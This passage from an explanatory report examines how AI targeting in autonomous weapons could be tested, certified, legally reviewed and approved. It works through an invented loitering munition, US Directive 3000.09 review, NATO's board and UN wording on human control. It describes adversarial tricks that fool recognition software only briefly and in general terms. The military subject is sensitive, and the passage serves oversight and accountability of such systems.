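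These scores are not estimates of how well fielded weapons work. The models were not trained on military data, and they lost points when the box they drew around a tank left out its barrel. But they only had to tell people from vehicles, not tanks from buses. Liezenga and colleagues conclude that training on military images is still crucial. They also call it an open question what counts as "reasonable performance" in military use, and a certifying authority would have to answer it.

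*What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons* (Cummings, 2026) examines crashes of self-driving cars in California in 2023, because armed forces rarely publish how their systems perform. In half of the crashes, another vehicle hit the car from behind, possibly because the car had braked for an obstacle that did not exist. That share is uncertain, since human drivers are also struck from behind in about 30 per cent of their crashes. A third of the crashes involved unexpected actions by others, 10 per cent involved missed objects, and 7 per cent involved bad planning. Developers had anticipated only the last two problems, and the main problems emerged only on real roads. Cummings therefore opposes relying on simulation alone and wants states to build physical test ranges, where weapons can be tested in realistic conditions without endangering anyone.

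Cummings goes further on generative AI, the technology behind chatbots. *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control* calls for a moratorium on using it to control or target weapons until developers can predict its errors and have real-world test facilities. Much of her evidence comes from GPT-4, which later models have far surpassed. But her main condition is that errors be predictable, and a model can make fewer errors without those errors becoming easier to predict.

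### What a certificate must state

A commander needs to know what the munition recognises, in which settings, and how this was established, so a certificate that only called it "95 per cent accurate" would be useless. The following example, with invented details, shows what a usable certificate might contain.

| Entry | Example for the loitering munition |
|---|---|
| Task | Find and attack tanks and tracked troop carriers, and nothing else |
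| Standard | Mistakes fewer than 1 in 1,000 civilian vehicles for armour, shown with 95 per cent confidence |
| Conditions of use | Open country, daylight, no snow or fog, at most 20 minutes of searching |
| Test evidence | Software version, places and dates of trials, number of trials, every error, who ran them |
| Expiry | After 12 months, or when anyone changes the software or camera |
| Grounds for withdrawal | An unexplained attack on a civilian vehicle, or a new enemy disguise that defeats the software |

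The standard should also set a minimum share of real tanks that the munition must find. Otherwise, software that never attacked anything would pass.

The authority's finding that a system performs well enough applies only under the conditions of use. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) draws a comparison with self-driving cars, which developers evaluate for particular roads, weather and traffic, and argues that these conditions are "part of the claim itself".

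The test evidence also needs an argument for why it supports the claim. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) calls the claim, evidence and argument together an assurance case. It reviews 240 testing practices for how well they suit agentic AI, meaning systems that pursue goals over many steps, use other software and often keep a memory. In June 2026 the US Department of War launched such a system, Agent Network, which scans intelligence and presents commanders with options. The department promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight".

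Richard and colleagues found that existing methods cannot support broad claims about how agentic systems will behave in the field. Narrower claims, such as those about a bounded type of mission, may be possible as methods mature. Expiry is especially important for these systems because an agent that stores what it has seen differs somewhat from the system that testers examined, even if nobody has updated it. Richard and colleagues therefore treat fielding as a decision that officials must keep making, with set expiry conditions and a named owner for the remaining uncertainty.

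A certificate should also end when the system's purpose changes. *Designing Lawful Military AI* (Assaad and Dorsey, 2025) recounts how Project Maven, a US program that began as a tool for analysing video, became a targeting tool after operators experimented with it. Even if the software stayed the same, evidence that it helps analysts search video does not show that it can safely nominate targets.

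US defence instructions already require programs to plan their testing, and supplementary guidance covers measures specific to AI, according to *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026). NATO set out in 2023 to develop a certification standard. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper by the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, asks Congress to require certification before the government awards a contract. Each system would come with a "model card" that lists the tests, representative training data, known failures and appropriate uses.

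The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy, by contrast, names "test and evaluation and certification" among the "blockers" to remove, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). A board can waive requirements that are not in statute, and the department wants to deploy the latest AI models within 30 days of their public release. That may be enough time to test an office assistant, but it is very little for the number of trials a weapon needs. Cummings adds that the government has significantly cut its staff for testing AI.

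### How many trials a standard requires

Suppose the standard is an error rate below 1 in 1,000, and testers hope to see no errors. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, the chance of no errors in n independent trials would be 0.999ⁿ. For 95 per cent confidence, the testers need this chance to be 5 per cent or less, so n must be at least ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.999, or about 2,995. They can fly the camera without a warhead past vehicles, but they need thousands of different encounters. These figures, like the others for the munition, are illustrative.

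Even a munition with a true error rate of 1 in 2,000, half the permitted rate, has only a 22 per cent chance of passing such a test by completing 2,995 trials without an error. The authority could allow one error, but would then need about 4,740 trials for the same confidence. It should decide in advance how many trials to run and how many errors to allow, because testers who keep going until the results meet the standard can eventually pass almost any system.

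Cummings's standard, "better than a human", requires a comparison. Assume that the software misidentifies 1 per cent of vehicles and soldiers misidentify 2 per cent. The testers accept a 5 per cent chance of calling the software better when it is not, and want an 80 per cent chance of detecting its real advantage. The usual formula is

n ≈ (1.645 + 0.842)² × (0.01 × 0.99 + 0.02 × 0.98) ÷ (0.02 − 0.01)²

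and gives roughly 1,830 trials of the software and as many of the soldiers. The result depends heavily on how good the soldiers are. If they make 5 per cent errors, about 220 trials of each are enough, but if they make 1.2 per cent, the testers need about 33,600.

A commander cannot work out from either calculation how many of the vehicles the munition attacks will be military, because that also depends on the mix of military and civilian vehicles in the traffic. Suppose the software scans 10,000 vehicles and flags 95 per cent of the military ones and, by mistake, 5 per cent of the civilian ones.

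| | 1 in 100 is military | Half are military |
|---|---|---|
| Military vehicles flagged | 95 | 4,750 |
| Civilian vehicles flagged | 495 | 250 |
| Share of flagged vehicles that are military | 16% | 95% |

The software is equally good at telling military vehicles from civilian ones in both columns. Near the front, 19 out of 20 vehicles it flags are military, but on an ordinary road only about one in six is. For 19 out of 20 to be military on the ordinary road too, the software would have to flag only about 1 in 2,000 civilian vehicles. The certificate's conditions of use should therefore include the expected mix of traffic, even though the munition's engineers have no influence over it.

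### When the battlefield differs from the test range

All three calculations assume that the trials resemble the battlefield. Statisticians call a difference between the two a distribution shift, and *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) distinguishes several kinds.

In a covariate shift, the pictures change, for example because of snow or a new camera. The 2,995 error-free trials put an upper bound on the error rate only for the kinds of scene that testers sampled, so they may provide no evidence about performance in snow. The trials must also be independent. Liezenga and colleagues compared models on 3,316 frames, more than 2,995, but the frames come from 80 videos at two sites. If software recognises a tank in one frame, it will probably recognise it in the next, so a certifying authority could not count every frame as a separate trial.

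The comparison with soldiers is just as fragile, because people and software fail in different ways. Software that outperforms soldiers on sharp pictures could do worse than them in sleet, where a soldier might use the vehicle's route or the behaviour of people around it. Two changes can make the third calculation inaccurate. Bad weather can raise the rate of false alarms, and the share of military vehicles can fall when an army withdraws, a change called label shift.

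In a concept shift, the right answer changes even though the image stays the same. A tank whose crew has just surrendered looks much like one that is about to fire. Better cameras and more trials would not solve this, since the munition's sensors may never detect the surrender.

Shifts in operating conditions can surprise even experienced users. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, Maven's image recognition was initially trained on footage of Afghanistan. When US forces tried to use it to monitor refugees in Ukraine after Russia's invasion, it was of little use until they added satellite images of Ukraine. In this case, people noticed the mismatch in time, and the task involved no attacks.

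Battlefield data can narrow the gap between how a system performs in tests and how it performs in combat. cep's *How to Prevent the Guernica of AI* reports that Ukraine's defence minister confirmed in March 2026 that the country trains targeting models on real combat data in Delta, its command system. This should help the models cope with mud, smoke and damaged vehicles. But testers have to keep some of the data out of training, because software can do well on pictures it has learned from and still fail on new ones. Data from one front is also weak evidence of how a system will perform in the next war.

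### Building legal tests into the software

If testing can't cover every situation, engineers could try to make the weapon itself apply the law. In *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices*, Kwik, Zurek and van Engers sketch how such a system might work. They have not built it and make no claims about whether it is feasible in practice.

The design separates perception from legal reasoning. Neural networks list the possible attacks, predict the possible results of each attack and their probabilities, and score each result for military advantage (MA) and incidental harm to civilians (IH). People assign numerical scores to many example results, and the networks learn to imitate their scoring.

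The software then applies explicit rules to filter the options. It rejects any attack that a weapons treaty prohibits or that would not achieve the commander's goals. For proportionality, the ratio of incidental harm to military advantage (IH ÷ MA) must not exceed p, the highest acceptable ratio. To minimise harm, the software gives priority to the attack with the lowest ratio. Where several targets offer about the same advantage, it selects the one that endangers civilians least, as Article 57(3) of Additional Protocol I requires. Finally, it ranks the remaining attacks by military advantage.

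The separation would help a certifying authority because lawyers and engineers could check the rules line by line, while testers measured the neural networks statistically. But correct arithmetic does not make an attack lawful if the numbers are arbitrary. Kwik and colleagues acknowledge that human commanders do not put figures on harm or advantage. Suppose p is 1 and one annotator scores an attack at 6 for harm and 4 for advantage. The ratio is 1.5, so the software rejects the attack. An equally careful annotator scores it at 4 for harm and 5 for advantage, and the software allows it.

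The rule for minimising harm can also select the more harmful attack, because it compares ratios of harm to advantage. If a small attack has a harm of 2 and an advantage of 5, and a large one has a harm of 6 and an advantage of 20, the ratios are 0.4 and 0.3. The software therefore selects the large attack, which does three times the harm. A commander may sometimes lawfully accept more harm for a much greater advantage, but the formula would require this whenever the ratio was lower.

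Assaad and Dorsey write that developers rarely build proportionality safeguards into their systems, and that doing so is arguably not technically possible. Kwik and colleagues show only that someone could write the program, which does not quite contradict this, because the difficulty is in finding justifiable scores to put into it.

Simpler rules are more promising because software can check whether the munition is inside its search area, whether its time limit has passed, and whether a building is on a list of protected sites. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes a general architecture in which software checks an AI agent's acts, as they happen, against machine-readable legal instruments, and people can revoke the agent's authority. The paper suggests that a military mission plan could be one such instrument. For the munition, this software would enforce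 limits people had already set, and people could revoke the munition's authority only while it had a radio link.

### Disputes over the standard

Proportionality is also difficult to certify, because there is no agreed score against which an authority could test a weapon. Cummings can reply that her proposal leaves this judgement to the person who certifies the target. A certificate would cover recognition and the effects of the warhead, and the commander would weigh the expected harm. This works when the target is a warehouse chosen before launch, but less well when the munition finds its target after launch, unless the search area and time are small.

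Enemies also adapt to what a weapon can do. *A perspective on civilian-to-defence research transfer to SDD* (2026) points out that existing safety certification assumes deterministic systems, which always respond to the same input in the same way, and that adversaries can undermine assurance based only on tests. Americans for Responsible Innovation cites research in which a few pieces of tape made software read a stop sign as a speed limit. Testing on random scenes can show that errors are rare, but an enemy who finds a scene that causes an error can recreate it repeatedly. In the worst case, the enemy could make civilian vehicles look like armour to the weapon.

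Certifiers can respond by hiring people to try to fool the munition before the enemy does, and by withdrawing the certificate when a new trick appears. These measures reduce the risk but do not allow certifiers to estimate it, because nobody can randomly sample tricks that the enemy has not yet invented. Withdrawal also depends on someone noticing the trick in the field and reporting it quickly, so an expiry date is a useful safeguard.

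"Better than human" has no agreed baseline. The F-15 pilots of 1994 had moments to identify a helicopter, while an analyst with an hour of video would make far fewer mistakes. A manufacturer could make its software look good by comparing it with tired soldiers looking at small screens. An average can also hide the errors that matter most, since software that makes half as many mistakes as soldiers overall might still attack more ambulances. IHL requires commanders to take all feasible precautions, so the fact that a person would have done worse does not excuse an attack.

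The authority could settle much of this by specifying the baseline in the certificate. Trained soldiers would judge the same scenes as the software, with the time and information they would have in the field, and the authority would publish separate error rates for ambulances, buses and other protected vehicles. It should also test soldiers using the software as decision support. If they perform better with the software than the munition does alone, a commander who can wait for a soldier's answer has little reason to launch the autonomous version.

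## Approval boards in defence ministries and NATO

Even with a certificate and a favourable legal opinion, the loitering munition reaches soldiers only if officials decide to develop it and, later, to field it. For most weapons, they make these decisions through ordinary procurement, where cost and delivery dates matter a great deal. For some autonomous weapons, the United States also requires a separate decision by senior officials, under published rules. NATO has a board with a similar-sounding job, but it mostly writes guidance.

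### Which weapons need senior approval in the United States

*DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) sets out the US Department of Defense's rules on autonomous weapons and replaced a 2012 version. The department has also used the name Department of War since September 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The directive binds the whole department, including the armed services, but it is internal policy, so the executive branch can rewrite it without a vote in Congress.

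The directive covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. It excludes mines, cyber tools, unarmed vehicles and any software that is not a weapon system. Every weapon it covers must go through testing and legal review, but only autonomous weapons may also need senior approval. A weapon is semi-autonomous if an operator selects the target, and autonomous if the weapon does. The operator can select a single target or a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, but a model of tank is too general to count. A loitering munition is therefore semi-autonomous when a soldier sends it after a column of tanks the soldier has seen, and autonomous when it is sent to search an area for anything armoured.

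Four kinds of weapon are exempt from senior approval and go through ordinary procurement:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
- supervised weapons that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people on board, against sudden or massed attacks;
- supervised weapons that defend unmanned vehicles and vessels on operations;
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects.

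"Supervised" means an operator can stop the weapon before it does unacceptable damage. The two defensive exemptions apply only to weapons that target objects, such as incoming missiles, not people.

The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons matters most for AI. Software in such a weapon may find possible targets, point them out and rank them, as long as an operator decides which ones to attack. Decision support built into a weapon therefore needs no senior approval, and a separate program that only lists targets may fall outside the directive altogether. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes that software count as a weapon system in its own right if it combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike. This would close the gap, but a few senior officials could not examine every update to every targeting program, so they would need a way to pick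 out the important updates.

Human Rights Watch (2023) complained that it was unclear who determines whether a weapon needs review. In practice the process starts with the service that wants the weapon, which must submit any weapon that requires approval and may ask a working group for advice. A programme that claims an exemption must document the claim before development and again before fielding, but the directive does not require the working group to check the claim.

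The answer also depends on how the service intends to use the weapon. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, reports that some weapons in service could operate autonomously but count as semi-autonomous only because of policy. Commanders need specific approval to use an exempt weapon outside its exemption, but a commander who is losing a battle could find that rule easier to break than a technical limit.

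### What the reviewers must verify

Three US officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who is the country's second-highest military officer. Before the weapon is fielded, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman must approve it again, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering as the third approver.

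The working group supports the senior reviewers. Its members come from the reviewers' offices, the department's legal, AI and operational test offices, and the Joint Staff, and all must be government employees or serving members of the armed forces. Michael Horowitz, the official who oversaw the 2023 revision, told Breaking Defense that the group would "put the paper package together" while the senior reviewers made the decision.

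| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgement | The design lets commanders and operators exercise it | Demonstrations show that the weapon, training and procedures allow it |
| Unintended attacks | The design keeps to the intended area and time, and accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets | Safety and security features are in place, and someone monitors for changes that could cause failures |
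| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests, including enemy countermeasures | Tests have assessed performance and shown that engineers can correct the software quickly |
| AI principles | Plans exist for following the department's principles | Use of the AI will follow them |
| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a full review |

None of these entries contains a number. The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", which it does not define, and a low probability of failure. Minimising failures, under the directive, means reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and expressly not to the lowest possible level. The under secretary for research oversees work on minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, but the directive sets none. A standard such as one error in 1,000 civilian vehicles would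 have to come from the programme's own requirements, and the reviewers would have to judge whether it was strict enough.

### The loitering munition before the reviewers

Suppose the US Army wants the loitering munition. Its programme office checks whether the munition needs senior approval. The soldier gives the munition a search area rather than a particular formation, so it is autonomous, and it searches for targets rather than defending a base or ship, so no exemption applies. The Army sends its request to the under secretary for policy, and the working group assembles the file.

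At this stage there are few test results, so the reviewers mainly examine the design. They should ask, for example, what happens when the munition searches for its full twenty minutes and finds nothing. The directive requires a weapon that cannot finish an engagement within its limits to end it or request operator input. If the munition has no radio link at that distance, the designers must make it disarm itself. The reviewers should also find out how the Army plans to test the munition against decoys, because design changes will be much cheaper now than after production starts.

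The Army later returns with its trial results, which show the weakness at dusk that would lead a legal reviewer to limit the munition to open country in daylight. The senior reviewers could refuse the munition or approve it within the same limits. A later version falls outside the scope of an approval if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures are substantially different. The Army needs fresh approval for such a version, before development and again before fielding. A version for use in towns would clearly need this.

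The rule also gives programme offices a reason to ask for broad approvals. If the original approval covered disguised armour, the Army can go ahead with software retrained to recognise tanks with tyres on them. With a narrower approval, it might have to go back to three very busy Pentagon officials. As with legal review, a broad approval is reasonable only if it comes with a test for retrained versions. The directive already requires testers to check that changes have not degraded critical safety features, but this is a weaker test than showing that the new software still ignores buses.

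In "cases of urgent military need", any of the four officials who take part in the reviews may ask the deputy secretary of defense for a waiver. The directive sets no time limit on waivers. They lift only the requirements for senior approval, so the duties to test the munition and to have lawyers review it, which are in other parts of the directive, still apply. *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, a legislative text in AGORA, a database of AI rules, would add to the US Code a duty to give notice of waivers.

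### A review with almost no public record

In 2019, seven years after the process began, a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had been required to undergo senior review (Breaking Defense, 2023). Horowitz later confirmed, before the 2023 revision, that no part of the department had yet triggered the full review (FedScoop, *Pentagon’s autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp*). After the revision, the Pentagon told DefenseScoop (2023) that it could not comment on the review of any particular weapon.

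Breaking Defense suggested that either no proposed weapon had met the criteria by the time of the 2019 statement, or the department had waived the review for those that did. Developers may also have kept an operator in the decision so that they could avoid the review, which would fit Tan's point about weapons that are semi-autonomous only by policy. In that case the directive worked as a deterrent. Horowitz thought it had at least established a commitment to human judgement. But nobody outside the department can tell which explanation is correct, and none of them shows that the reviewers would reject a bad weapon.

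### The June 2026 order and the new drone organisations

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It gave the department 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09 and requires a review every year after that. The update was still pending when Tan's article appeared on 24 July, and there seems to be no published revision since. The 2023 text is therefore the best available guide to the rules, though it may already be out of date inside the Pentagon.

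The order tells agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", which could conflict with its call for rigorous testing and its request for standard test methods within 120 days. It replaces a Biden-era memorandum that, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), had burdened the adoption of AI. The order keeps responsibility with commanders and heads of agencies, which the Council on Foreign Relations contrasts with oversight by external regulators. The updated directive could drop senior approval, although the order itself does not abolish it.

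Senator Ruben Gallego (2026), a Democrat and former Marine, wrote to the defence secretary a week later to ask how the department would manage the risks. He argued for careful review on military grounds, because an adversary could trick a hastily fielded weapon into hitting American troops, allies or local civilians in order to make the host country restrict US access to its bases. According to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), Gallego also asked whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a new Pentagon organisation, had staff dedicated to preventing civilian harm. A draft defence act that a Senate committee finished on 10 June would write the existing review process into law (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). The department could then no longer drop the process just by rewriting its own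 directive.

The Department of War's memo *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (29 June 2026) has drawn less notice but may matter more for a weapon like the loitering munition. It puts one official, the portfolio manager, in charge of most smaller drones, unmanned boats and ground vehicles, along with the software that makes them autonomous. The manager decides when programmes move from one stage to the next, sets their safety certification standards, oversees their operational tests, and determines when they are ready for mass production. The manager can also halt the fielding of any system, as far as the law allows.

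The memo does not cancel Directive 3000.09, so the munition would still need senior approval. But the reviewers would now receive a file from an organisation whose head wrote the safety standard, oversaw the tests and is responsible for delivering the weapon. The memo tells the rest of the department that "speed of execution is paramount". It does keep one line of authority separate by requiring the department's general counsel to approve and supervise the manager's lawyers.

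The planned Autonomous Warfare Command would bring together the forces that use such weapons. Defence secretary Pete Hegseth announced it on 30 September (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). An internal memo of 30 November gives 1 October 2027 as the target date for it to begin operating (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The command needs legislation, and its planners want it to have some of the powers of a military service, including over acquisition. If Congress does not act, the secretary could delegate existing powers instead, according to the memo.

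The milestones Vincent reports include no change to weapons review. But if the command starts buying its own weapons, someone will have to decide who submits them for approval. The directive gives this duty to the military departments, the defence agencies and Special Operations Command, which also buys its own equipment. The updated directive should add the new command to that list, or it may be unclear whether its weapons have to go to the reviewers.

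### NATO's Data and AI Review Board

NATO's defence ministers created the Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board in October 2022. Each member state nominates one person, who may come from government, a university, industry or civil society. The board's task is to turn NATO's six principles for the responsible use of AI into practical tools. The principles are lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation.

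The main tool was to be a certification standard, which the board began developing on 7 February 2023 and was due to finish by the end of that year (NATO, 2023). The standard would help industry and public institutions check that new AI projects complied with international law and NATO's values. In its published description of the board's functions, NATO calls it a "process standard", meaning it would cover how a team develops and manages a system. A process standard can require a team to record its test results, but it does not by itself establish how often software mistakes a bus for a troop carrier. NATO's standard would therefore not be certification in the sense used here.

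It is unclear whether the board ever issued the standard or whether anyone used it. The revised AI strategy that NATO adopted in July 2024, about six months after the deadline, does not mention the standard. According to the strategy, NATO still has to develop a baseline of best practice for testing and certification, and it plans to use a network of test centres linked to its innovation programme. This suggests that the original plan had stalled or changed, although the board could have issued a document for internal use.

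The board would have little power even with the standard in place. Within NATO's own organisations, the leaders of AI projects periodically assess themselves against the six principles, and those organisations are to comply with the standard once the board issues it. Member states may choose to use the board's tools. Most of the alliance's weapons belong to its members, so an army that bought the loitering munition would not need the board's permission or have to tell the board about it.

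Self-assessment has some value, because a project leader who must explain how operators can switch a system off may discover that the operators can't. It is much less useful when an honest answer would delay the project. According to NATO's description, the board also "must ensure" that its work does not raise unnecessary barriers to the rapid adoption of AI. This instruction is odd for a body that is supposed to catch bad projects, though reasonable for an advisory body.

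### Other national arrangements

Sweden and the Netherlands use standing committees for the narrower question of whether a weapon is lawful. Sweden's delegation includes legal, military, medical and technical experts, and it can call for changes to a weapon's design or limits on its use. The Dutch committee advises the defence minister. Britain relies more on named individuals. Under Joint Service Publication 936, the defence ministry's 2024 directive on AI, the ministry's main organisations must appoint senior officers to answer for the responsible use of AI.

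The Swedish mix of members has an advantage over the American one, since a doctor or an outside engineer may notice a problem that procurement officials have come to accept. But the Swedish committee rules only on legality, so it cannot reject a lawful munition because it is useless. The US reviewers can, and they decide twice, first while the design can still be changed and again once test results are available.

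The US and NATO arrangements differ most in how far their decisions bind anyone:

| | Members | Independence | Binding force | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US senior review | Two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs | Separate from the service that wants the weapon, but in the same department | Approval required, unless exempt or waived | Rules published, decisions secret |
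| US portfolio manager | One official, who reports to the deputy secretary | Runs the programmes | Decides on programme stages and can halt fielding | Founding memo published |
| NATO board | One nominee from each member state | Nominees may come from outside government | Voluntary for member states | Aims published, fate of the standard unclear |

### Independence and speed

There is a good case for keeping approval inside the chain of command. The reviewers can see classified information about enemy jammers and decoys, and they can call on the department's own testers and lawyers. They can also stop a weapon, while an outside panel could usually only recommend stopping it. Secrecy matters too, because the most important part of the munition's file is the list of things that fool it, which an enemy could exploit. The US reviewers also have some distance from the programmes they judge. The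 Army's request goes to people who do not work for the Army, and the under secretary for policy does not buy weapons.

The case against is that the reviewers work for the same secretary and share the goal of fielding weapons quickly. The under secretary for acquisition approves the fielding of weapons and is also responsible for the system that delivers them. The June memo further reduces the separation between the reviewers and the weapons portfolio by creating an executive board to direct the portfolio manager. The deputy secretary, who can waive the reviews, chairs the board, and its members include the vice chairman and the under secretaries for research and acquisition. Of the four officials who take part in senior reviews, only the under secretary for policy is not a named member. These officials may still judge each weapon honestly, but they would be deciding on products of a portfolio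 they help direct.

They also depend on others for evidence. The department's operational test office is the natural source of independent results, and its director approves the test plans of major programmes and any others placed under the office's oversight. The portfolio manager's systems exclude current major programmes, so cheap drones like the munition may escape this scrutiny unless someone places them under that oversight. The Pentagon's 2026 budget request would cut the test office's funding by two-thirds, according to Liang. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) cites an audit by Congress's watchdog, which found that the office created in 2022 to oversee responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026, so reviewers with hard questions about the munition may find few people available to answer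 them.

The argument about speed is harder to assess. Two rounds of approval by very senior officials could clearly cause delay, and the directive sets no deadline for their decisions. The course of a war can change before a committee meets, and a delay can lead to deaths if the weapon would have protected soldiers or replaced a less accurate one. *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo Hegseth issued in November 2026 to shorten the approval of weapons that shoot down drones. But supervised weapons that defend bases and ships against drone attacks are already exempt from senior review, so any delays in fielding them must come mostly from elsewhere. For weapons that do need senior review, the Pentagon has not published how long a review takes or whether it has ever completed one.

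The department could publish the yearly numbers of reviews, refusals and waivers, and the average time to a decision, without helping an enemy fool any particular weapon. These figures would show whether the reviewers ever refuse anything and whether waivers have become routine. The department could also give the director of operational test a vote alongside the three reviewers. The director's staff already sit in the working group, and unlike the under secretary for acquisition, the director is not responsible for delivering weapons.

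## What rules on human control require

Before the US reviewers approve the loitering munition, they must check that its design allows "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Campaigners and many other governments prefer different wording, and the phrases differ in who they require to control what. Lena Trabucco, a researcher in international law, points out in an article for the Modern War Institute that the law of armed conflict requires attacks to comply with rules such as distinction and proportionality but does not explicitly require human control.

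In 2023, the UN's group of governmental experts on autonomous weapons agreed that control is needed to uphold compliance with the law. The ICRC quotes this passage in a submission to the UN Secretary-General. If control is only a means of obeying existing rules, a state can argue that a well-tested weapon needs little control. Supporters of a separate rule on control want that rule to apply even when the weapon performs well.

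### The competing formulas

The British campaign group Article 36 introduced the term "meaningful human control" in 2013. *Key elements of meaningful human control* (Moyes, 2016) gives the full phrase as "meaningful human control over individual attacks". In the original version, which Trabucco summarises, the operator and the planners need to know about the target area, the aims of the mission, the weapon's immediate and longer-term effects there, and why any specific object was suggested as a target. A person must start the attack with a positive action, and those who assess the information and carry out the attack must answer for the outcome.

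The soldier who launches the munition takes a positive action, but nobody knows at launch which vehicle the software will select or why. The munition fails the test if each strike is an individual attack, but might pass if the launch and the whole search are one attack. Lawyers disagree about when an attack with such a weapon begins.

The US formula requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate" levels of judgement over the use of force. The Congressional Research Service's primer describes "appropriate" as a flexible term with no fixed level for every situation. People must be involved in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, but they need not control it manually. Directive 3000.09 also requires that operators have training and an interface they can readily understand. A commander who knows the munition's weaknesses and sets sensible limits on where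 and for how long it operates could therefore meet the standard without seeing a target. According to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained*, the United States has consistently opposed fixed formulas such as "meaningful human control" in the UN talks.

This flexibility is justified because a ship's crew under missile attack has less time than an army looking for parked tanks. But an outsider cannot check compliance with a standard that doesn't state the level of human control it requires.

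The UN group's latest wording, in a report it adopted by consensus on 4 September 2026, is "control and human judgment". The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention* records the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, telling a preparatory meeting that the report required control and human judgement to ensure compliance with the international law that applies in armed conflict, and that it specified how people exercise them. An earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), had "context-appropriate human judgement and control". In the new word order, "human" no longer clearly describes "control". According to a United Nations transcript, Greece preferred the old wording but accepted the change because the text made clear that humans exercise the control.

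In another United Nations transcript, the chair said that a weapon falls under the report because of what the weapon can do, not what its makers designed it for. The munition would therefore be covered even if the army normally used it in a mode that waits for a soldier's approval. The US directive, by contrast, classes some weapons that could act alone as semi-autonomous because of policy. The two texts share one exception, for a specific group of targets, such as a formation, that people themselves have identified.

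Some states already read the new wording narrowly. Turkey put on record that the wording creates no legal standard beyond existing IHL and does not require constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use. Russia said that human control is important but that states should decide its forms and methods. On these readings, the wording mostly restates duties that commanders already have.

Some useful detail also disappeared from the report in the final negotiations. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026), states including Russia and the United States insisted on changes that weakened the text. The final version does not mention design and development, ethical considerations, predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. Predictability is the most serious loss, because an area and a time limit achieve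 little if nobody can foresee what the munition will do within them. Legal reviewers still have to consider predictability under existing law, but the report no longer mentions it. The report is not a treaty, and JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that the November review conference did not agree to negotiate one.

### The ICRC's position

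The ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026), a statement of 18 November, called on governments to act immediately so that people keep "meaningful human control", the campaigners' term, when armies use force. Six days later, its president argued at the UN Security Council that people must stay in control of the fighting, whatever weapons and methods armies use (Spoljaric, 2026, *ICRC president*).

The ICRC does not insist on the phrase, however. In its submission to the Secretary-General, it argued that the principle of control should guide a treaty even if the treaty did not list human control as a requirement. It made more specific demands in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), written in August for the final session of the UN group. It wanted states to keep the draft's practical measures on human judgement and control and its requirements for realistic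 testing and predictable, reliable targeting functions. It also proposed two rules that go beyond existing law.

One proposed rule would ban autonomous weapons that people trigger by their presence, or whose target profile represents people. The ICRC finds it difficult to envisage realistic combat in which such weapons would not pose a significant risk to civilians or to wounded and surrendering soldiers. It also fears that police forces, armed groups and criminals would acquire them. The other proposed rule would restrict autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as tanks. A tank is less likely than a requisitioned bus to have become a civilian object before the strike.

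The loitering munition satisfies both rules, since it looks for tanks and tracked troop carriers. The people inside do not change this, because the proposed ban depends on what triggers the weapon. A version trained to recognise soldiers on foot would be banned however accurate it was and however small its search area. This makes compliance with the ICRC's rules much easier to check than compliance with a general duty of control. But a state would have to give up an anti-personnel weapon even for an area where it was confident that only enemy fighters remained.

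### Checkable requirements for the munition

The UN group's December 2025 draft lists detailed measures, although the draft was provisional and most of the measures use the word "should". They include limits on target types, duration, area and number of engagements; a responsible chain of command; training; and a way to deactivate the weapon. The table turns these measures into requirements for the munition, using invented figures.

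| Requirement | Setting for the munition | What an inspector could check |
|---|---|---|
| Target type | Tanks and tracked troop carriers, never people | Target classes in the approved software |
| Area | 2 by 3 kilometres of open country | Launch log, and whether the software refuses towns |
| Duration | 20 minutes, after which it disarms itself | Trials in which it finds no target |
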